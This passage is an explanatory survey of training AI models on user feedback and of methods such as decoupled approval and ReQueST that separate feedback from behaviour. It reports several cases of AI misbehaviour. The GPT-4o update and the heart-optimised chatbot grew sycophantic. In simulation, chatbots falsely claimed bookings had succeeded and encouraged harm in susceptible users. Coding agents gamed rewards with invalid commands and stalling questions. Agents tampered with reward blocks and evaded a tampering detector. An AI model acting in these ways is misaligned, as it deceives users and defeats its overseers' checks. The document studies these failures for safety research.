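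The reply is weakest when the goal itself can change. Suppose flattery has changed what a person wants from an assistant. If the assistant assumes her goal is fixed, it will take her new votes as evidence of what she wanted all along, and will learn the wrong goal even though it did not try to change her. If it instead allows for change and serves whatever she wants at the time, it gains by making her want something easier to provide.

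*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds. It gives efficient learning algorithms for repeated games and measures success against the best pair of strategies in hindsight. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in what it calls the adaptive setting. In this kind of theory, "adaptive" usually means that later rounds can depend on earlier play, which would include preferences that change because of what the assistant did.

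## What happens when the feedback comes from the people a system serves?

Developers of deployed systems can also learn from their users, who rate answers, send hearts, accept suggested code or complain. These signals cost little to collect, and they come from people with a real problem to solve. Paid judges follow researchers' guidelines, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. A programmer also finds out whether suggested code is worth keeping, which a paid judge who reads it once may never learn.

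In return, the developers give up control over the sample. They can choose what a paid judge sees and get a judgment on every item, but users decide for themselves whether to vote, what to ask and whether to come back. The system's behaviour can affect all of these decisions and the votes themselves.

### Three ways for approval to rise

Suppose an update makes a chatbot more flattering. Of its 1,000 users, 400 like the change and 600 dislike it. One in ten of those who like it presses thumbs-up, and one in twenty of those who dislike it presses thumbs-down. Over the next month, half of the dissatisfied users leave. Then 100 of the dissatisfied users who stayed get used to the flattery and start to like it.

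| | Like it | Dislike it | True approval among current users | Votes | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 400 | 600 | 40% | 40 up, 30 down | 57% |
| After 300 users leave | 400 | 300 | 57% | 40 up, 15 down | 73% |
| After 100 users change their minds | 500 | 200 | 71% | 50 up, 10 down | 83% |

The chatbot has not changed since launch, but its recorded approval has risen from 57% to 83%. Recorded approval is too high in every row because satisfied users vote more often (non-response bias). A survey of randomly chosen current users would remove this bias and give the true figures of 40%, 57% and 71%.

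The survey would still miss the people who left. If the developers surveyed them too, they would find that 500 of the original 1,000 users now like the update. The rise from 40% to 50% comes entirely from the 100 people who changed their minds. No sampling method would let the developers determine whether those people discovered a real benefit or just lowered their standards.

When users leave, the mix of questions changes too. If the users who stay mostly want company, the next round of feedback will contain many conversations about relationships and few about tax returns. The reward model then has little data on tax returns to learn from, however well it predicts the votes it receives.

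### What silence counts as

Han and colleagues worked on Meta's AI chatbot, where users could press and hold a response to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses received one. The team labelled those responses 1 and the rest 0, so a correct answer that nobody reacted to got the same label as a bad one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation of an open-source training framework, describes a similar rule for code suggestions. If the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the system records a rejection, even if the user was interrupted.

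A reaction is also harder to interpret than a comparison. When a judge compares two answers to the same question, the question can't explain the choice, but a heart may reflect a cheerful user or an earlier part of the conversation. To measure this disadvantage, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one random response from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from crowdworkers who had judged every pair, so the test does not cover errors from users' silence or from who chooses to react.

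### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

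OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail and was more careful about the cause. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

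Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

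These accounts show that OpenAI added the thumbs signal, that the finished model was more sycophantic and that the tests failed to stop it, but not that the thumbs signal caused the problem. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports the obvious test of training the same model with and without the thumbs signal. They also give no figures on who voted or who stopped using ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell how much non-response or user selection contributed.

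The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on users' votes. OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' votes favour flattery, a model trained partly on those votes will tend to do well in a trial that counts them.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some of these measures have their own selection problems, since volunteers may differ from other users and only people who stay can report long-term satisfaction.

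User feedback also helped expose the failure. In the two days after launch, OpenAI monitored it along with other signals and found what the earlier tests had missed. The company noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses to predict the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. All three versions were also trained using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which were trained on paid annotators' judgements. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

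| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. The number of hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

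Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of 0.25 in that score means the original version's answer would win about 56% of comparisons.

The optimised versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Ending conversations early could by itself raise the measured rate of hearts. A conversation with one heart has a rate of 10% if it lasts ten messages and 20% if it lasts five.

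The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so repeated rounds of this training could plausibly attract more people who use the chatbot for those purposes. One round of testing cannot show whether that happens.

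The reward model was nonetheless very good at the task it was trained for. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried that version. It is harder to establish whether hearts measure satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that if the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But a user who enjoys the chatbot may both send hearts and return, so this correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes people stay. The example of the flattering update also shows that staying is not proof of quality.

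### Learning whom to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if some users reward harmful behaviour. They used language models to play the users because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The main model they trained was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training.

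In four settings, the simulated users asked the chatbot for support with personal problems, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision or an opinion on politics. In each round, the chatbot's latest policy held many conversations and received ratings. The highest-rated conversations became examples to imitate and the lowest-rated became examples to avoid. The policy then trained on them with KTO, an algorithm that needs only responses marked good or bad rather than paired comparisons.

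When every simulated user could be exploited, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool failed but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the support conversations susceptible, with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the chatbot wasn't told that these users were gullible, so other cues in their backgrounds were enough.

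A simple calculation shows why average ratings might not reveal this. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and sensible advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the figures are 20% and 80%. Sensible advice for everyone earns 79.0% approval. Encouraging everyone earns 21.4%. A policy that encourages only the susceptible 2% earns

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2%

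Targeting therefore earns the highest approval, but only 1.2 points more than sensible advice for everyone.

The team tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into each round did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the support and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

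The harm was hard to detect with standard tests. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved some benchmark scores but did not reduce the harm in the support conversations.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can find and exploit a small group, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. The simulated users don't leave or change their standards between rounds, so the policy exploited weaknesses that were already there. Paid judges are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. An exception is a setup like Anthropic's, where crowdworkers rated answers in their own conversations.

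### Retraining every few hours

Coding assistants now learn from users far more often than chatbots did in the experiments above. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a system that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developer, Cursor, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

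In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures cover the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The benefit came mostly from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

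However, this reward lets the policy control when it gets feedback, so the policy can fail the same way as the chatbot that stopped writing concise answers.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Cursor's coding agent. The team could release a new version as often as every five hours, so nearly all the training data came from the current policy, which limits distribution shift. In tests with users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

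The agent also learned to avoid negative feedback. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of −0.6, while issuing an invalid command has a reward of 0. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is non-response caused by the policy, and it combines the statistical problem with the problem of incentives. The developers fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

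In another case, the agent put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was making edits less often and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues still make a good case for learning from real users. A computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and any simulated user introduces errors of its own. They also argue that real users who need to get something done are hard to fool, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. That argument is stronger for coding than for personal advice, because broken code tends to be easy to notice. Even in coding, the developers say they caught the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, and a company that wasn't tracking the rate of edits might have missed it.

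### Do users reward the wrong kind of agreement?

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human ones in about 92% of test cases. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

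| User's claim | Chatbot Arena: users of a public comparison site | Anthropic's data: crowdworkers | Community Alignment: annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, real users did not prefer agreement more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but the two groups differed sharply on invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken belief that they had treated someone fairly. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to judges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using real users. It therefore does not establish that people want to be told they are right in their own disputes.

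Even a weak preference can have a large effect on a policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, analyses how optimising against a learned reward changes a policy's tendency to endorse false beliefs. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and people prefer those answers only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the formula given earlier for the best policy puts the new share of flattering answers at about 86%.

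That change is hard to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree about the role of RLHF partly because they count how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. That count depends on both how hard the objection pushes and how firmly the model held its answer. The same push could lower one model's confidence from 90% to 77% and another's from 55% to 31%, but only the second would change its answer. Training after the initial language training mostly affects how firmly a model holds its answers.

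A chatbot's context matters too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is firmer evidence than OpenAI had about memory in 2025, although a short profile differs from ChatGPT's memory.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The study does not prove that users preferred the risky parts, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

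Such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The mix of topics changed, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the model, its users or the users who chose to rate it had changed most. Better models may have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make risky conversations a larger share of the ratings even if they had not become more common overall. New models may also have changed who used Claude and how willing people were to confide in it.

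Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, often by saying they regretted it. Ratings were above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and a person who still holds such a belief has little reason to press thumbs-down.

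## How can feedback be separated from the behaviour it judges?

A user who rates a chatbot's answer has already read it, so the answer may have changed the standards she rates it by. One way to separate feedback from behaviour is decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and asks people about a different one. Another method, ReQueST, is to ask people about imagined behaviour before the agent acts at all.

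### One action to carry out and another to judge

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, wanted to remove the incentive for tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the feedback. Their agent learns from approval, a rating that already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. It can therefore aim for the highest approval at each step without adding up later rewards. At each step, the agent

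1. draws an action a from its policy and carries it out;
2. draws a second action k from the same policy, independently of the first, and asks the judge to rate it;
3. receives the rating, which a may have corrupted;
4. adjusts its policy using the rating of k alone.

The adjustment is an ordinary policy-gradient update:

change in policy parameters = learning rate × rating × ∇ log π(k)

Here π(k) is the probability of k in the current situation, and ∇ log π(k) is the change in the parameters that raises it fastest. Suppose k deserves a rating of δ(k), but a adds an offset c to whatever rating comes next. The average update is then proportional to

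E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last term splits into two averages because the agent drew a and k independently. The second of those averages is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π(k)] = Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The average update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings. In ordinary learning, however, a and k are the same action, so the offset arrives exactly when the agent is learning about the action that caused it, and the two averages cannot be separated.

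For example, suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1, while a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating that follows.

| Action carried out | Action judged | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

An ordinary learner always asks about the action it has just carried out, so it compares a rating of 1 for the honest action with 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. If a decoupled learner independently chooses which action to carry out and which to ask about, each at even odds, its ratings average 6 for the honest action and 5 for tampering. The offset raises both averages by 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

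The offset cancels only on average. If a single logistic parameter sets the odds in this example, the average update is 0.25 with or without tampering, but the updates vary about 15 times as much with tampering, so the learner would need roughly 220 times as many ratings to estimate the right direction equally well. The noise shrinks as tampering becomes rarer.

### Apples and movable blocks

Most simulated environments cannot test this idea, because they deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot touch. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D world without such a channel. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

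Uesato and colleagues tested their agents there on a task in which small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The judge was a neural network trained on the task with secure rewards, without any specific penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The table gives averages over two training runs.

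| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

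The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate.

Much of the improvement over ordinary learning came from training on approval one step at a time, without decoupling. An agent trained this way did not go looking for the blocks, but it did pick them up when its route to the apples passed close by. Decoupling mostly removed this tampering. In a second task, where the judge had learned to mark down tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

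The penalty failed even though its detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The agent had overoptimised against the detector, just as an agent can overoptimise against a reward model.

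These rates do not predict how often agents would tamper in other settings. Kumar and colleagues say they had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples in several experiments, because agents never discovered tampering if the blocks were too far away.

### Why independent draws were not enough for Q-learning

The Q-learning version keeps a running value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. It then updates the value of the action it asks about. Uesato and colleagues found that this version could learn to tamper in the honest-or-tampering example, even though it drew its two actions independently.

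To see why, suppose the agent picks the action with the higher value 90% of the time in both draws. While tampering has the higher value, ratings average 10 for the honest action and 9 for tampering. But the agent seldom asks about the honest action, so that action's value rises slowly. When it overtakes the value of tampering, the agent mostly stops tampering, and ratings of the honest action now average only 2. Because the agent asks about the honest action most of the time, that action's value falls quickly. The value of tampering hardly changes, so it is soon the higher of the two again.

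The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both depend on the policy, which changes over time. Questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with periods of tampering. This statistical fault in how the learner samples its questions brings back the incentive that decoupling should have removed.

The remedy is to divide each update by the probability that the agent asks that question, much as importance weighting does. Each action's value then moves at the same average speed, however often the agent asks about it. The policy-gradient update already includes this division, because ∇ log π(k) = ∇π(k)/π(k).

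Uesato and colleagues ran each Q-learning agent 100 times on this example from random starting values. The agent with the correction favoured the honest action at least 80% of the time in 98 runs. The agent without it did so in 15 runs, and the agent using ordinary approval learning did so in none. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

### Corruption that favours one action

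The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The next table shows what happens under other kinds of corruption, again with both draws at even odds.

| Effect of tampering on the rating that follows | Average for honest action | Average for tampering | Learner moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
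| Adds 10 to any rating | 6 | 5 | Honest action |
| Replaces any rating with 10 | 5.5 | 5 | Honest action, more slowly |
| Swaps the two actions' ratings | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 | Tampering |

Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the ratings of that same action, as in the bottom row. Such an action is less dangerous when rare. If the agent tampers with probability q, the average rating for tampering is 10q, which is below the honest action's 1 when q is under 10%. Training therefore moves a policy towards honesty if it starts below that threshold and towards tampering if it starts above. The researchers suspect, but did not prove, that something like this helped in REALab, where the assumption does not hold exactly.

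The proof applies less to chatbots than it may seem to. Most of their feedback consists of comparisons, in which an equal offset to both responses cancels anyway. Decoupling could help more with single ratings, such as thumbs-up votes. But while asking about an action in REALab cannot move a block, a judge has to read a chatbot's answer to rate it, and the answer may persuade her to rate it too highly. Sending a different answer to the user would not prevent that.

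### A judge who can see ahead

Decoupled approval also needs a judge who can predict where an action will lead. This is harder than in ordinary training because the agent often doesn't carry out the action being rated, so the judge doesn't see the result. The right rating may also depend on the agent's skill. For example, a short cut along a cliff edge is a good choice only if the robot can walk it without stumbling. The experiments used a network already trained to do the task well as the judge, so they don't show whether people could give ratings good enough to learn from.

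Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, MONA, on language models. It trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of where the step is likely to lead, and gives the step no credit for rewards that arrive later. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its code passed these tests but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests.

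The MONA result supports learning from approval one step at a time, but it does not test decoupling, because MONA does not draw a separate action for judgement. The researchers note that an agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer, and that the method cannot prevent flattery within a single answer. They also warn that it may stop an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand, and they do not recommend it for today's systems.

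### Lasting changes in what the judge wants

Kumar and colleagues count a lasting change in a user's preferences as corruption, because they define the true reward by what she wanted before any manipulation. The blocks in REALab can represent one such change, in which a judge becomes permanently more generous to everything. The proof also covers this case, because it holds however long an equal offset lasts. But the blocks cannot represent a judge coming to like one kind of behaviour, a change that flattery is likely to produce.

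In the earlier two-round example, a round of flattery raises approval of flattering answers from 60% to 90%, while approval of candid answers stays at 70%. A decoupled learner compares 70% with 60% in the first round and gets no credit for the later 90%, so it has no incentive to change people's tastes. But it will still flatter some people while it learns, and if they get used to it, the learner will compare 70% with 90% and move towards flattery. Decoupling cannot restore people's original standards, which the counterfactual method described earlier aims at.

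### Asking before acting

In decoupled approval, feedback still arrives while the agent is acting in the world. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, ReQueST, that collects feedback beforehand. ReQueST first trains a generative model on recordings of an environment to estimate how likely a trajectory is. It then uses the model to invent trajectories, and people label each moment in them as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of reward models learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until people are satisfied with what the ensemble has learned. The agent acts in the real environment only after this, planning with the generative model and the learned reward.

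Each question is the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J and invents one trajectory for each.

| Aim | J(τ) | What the label can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Average KL divergence of each reward model's prediction from the ensemble's average | Behaviour that the reward models disagree about |
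| High reward | Sum of predicted rewards | Behaviour that the ensemble overrates |
| Low reward | Minus the sum of predicted rewards | Unsafe behaviour |
| Novelty | Average distance from trajectories that people have already labelled | Behaviour unlike anything judged so far |

High-reward questions expose the errors that a policy would otherwise find during training. In the earlier example, where the reward model always scores longer answers higher, such a question would show people a three-paragraph answer, and they would mark it down before any policy had learned to write one. Reddy and colleagues added low-reward questions to collect examples of danger, but these could also reveal good behaviour that the reward model undervalues. If it scored concise answers far too low, a low-reward question would show people a concise answer, and they could correct the mistake.

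The weight λ sets how realistic the selected trajectory must be. Suppose one trajectory has a J of 3 and a log probability of −40, and another has a J of 1 and a log probability of −10. With λ at 0, ReQueST selects the first. With λ at 0.1, J plus λ times the log probability is −1 for the first and 0 for the second, so ReQueST selects the second. People may not understand the trajectories they see if λ is too low, but ReQueST never selects anything unusual if it is too high.

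Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a map while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. Agents that gathered their questions for the user by moving around the training environment never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

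That task suited ReQueST because it could get feedback on any position on the map and the other methods could not. When the training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than those methods on the map task or on recognising handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse, but it did outperform them in a car-racing game. The best value of λ also varied by task, because the racing game needed realistic trajectories and the map task was designed to need unrealistic ones. In the racing game, leaving out low-reward questions hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road unless ReQueST specifically searched for trajectories in which it did.

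### Tests with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena with no walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The first 500 curves were for clips of random behaviour, and another 200 were for clips that the current reward model scored very high or very low.

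The ReQueST agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an ordinary agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training came from contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those falls from the recordings and repeated the training, the finished agent was about as safe. However, the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, compared with the ordinary agent's three. It also needed a programmed bonus for eating an apple, because the contractors' curves rewarded only getting closer to one.

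In another version of the arena, blocks stored the ordinary agent's reward, as in REALab. That agent moved the blocks as far apart as it could and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent collected apples, because the contractor had followed instructions to mark down clips in which the agent came close to a block. ReQueST therefore required someone to recognise the tampering in advance. Decoupled approval does not require this, so the two methods could complement each other.

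ReQueST depends even more on its model of the environment, which took 16 times as many hours of human work as the reward model. The agent can easily explore imagined behaviour, but only after people have explored the real environment for it. In the reward-agnostic method described earlier, the agent does that exploring itself. Rahtz and colleagues note that few people can safely explore some tasks, such as flying a helicopter. In other tasks, accidents happen without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so recordings of safe behaviour may not show a model what a broken cup looks like.

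Developers can already get feedback on a single chatbot answer before any user sees it, by paying a judge to read it. A hypothetical conversation is harder to produce because somebody has to predict the user's replies. To ask whether months of flattery would be good for a person, developers would need a model of how that person would change. If this model wrongly predicted that people soon tire of flattery, judges would see conversations in which flattery did little harm, and the reward model would learn from those.
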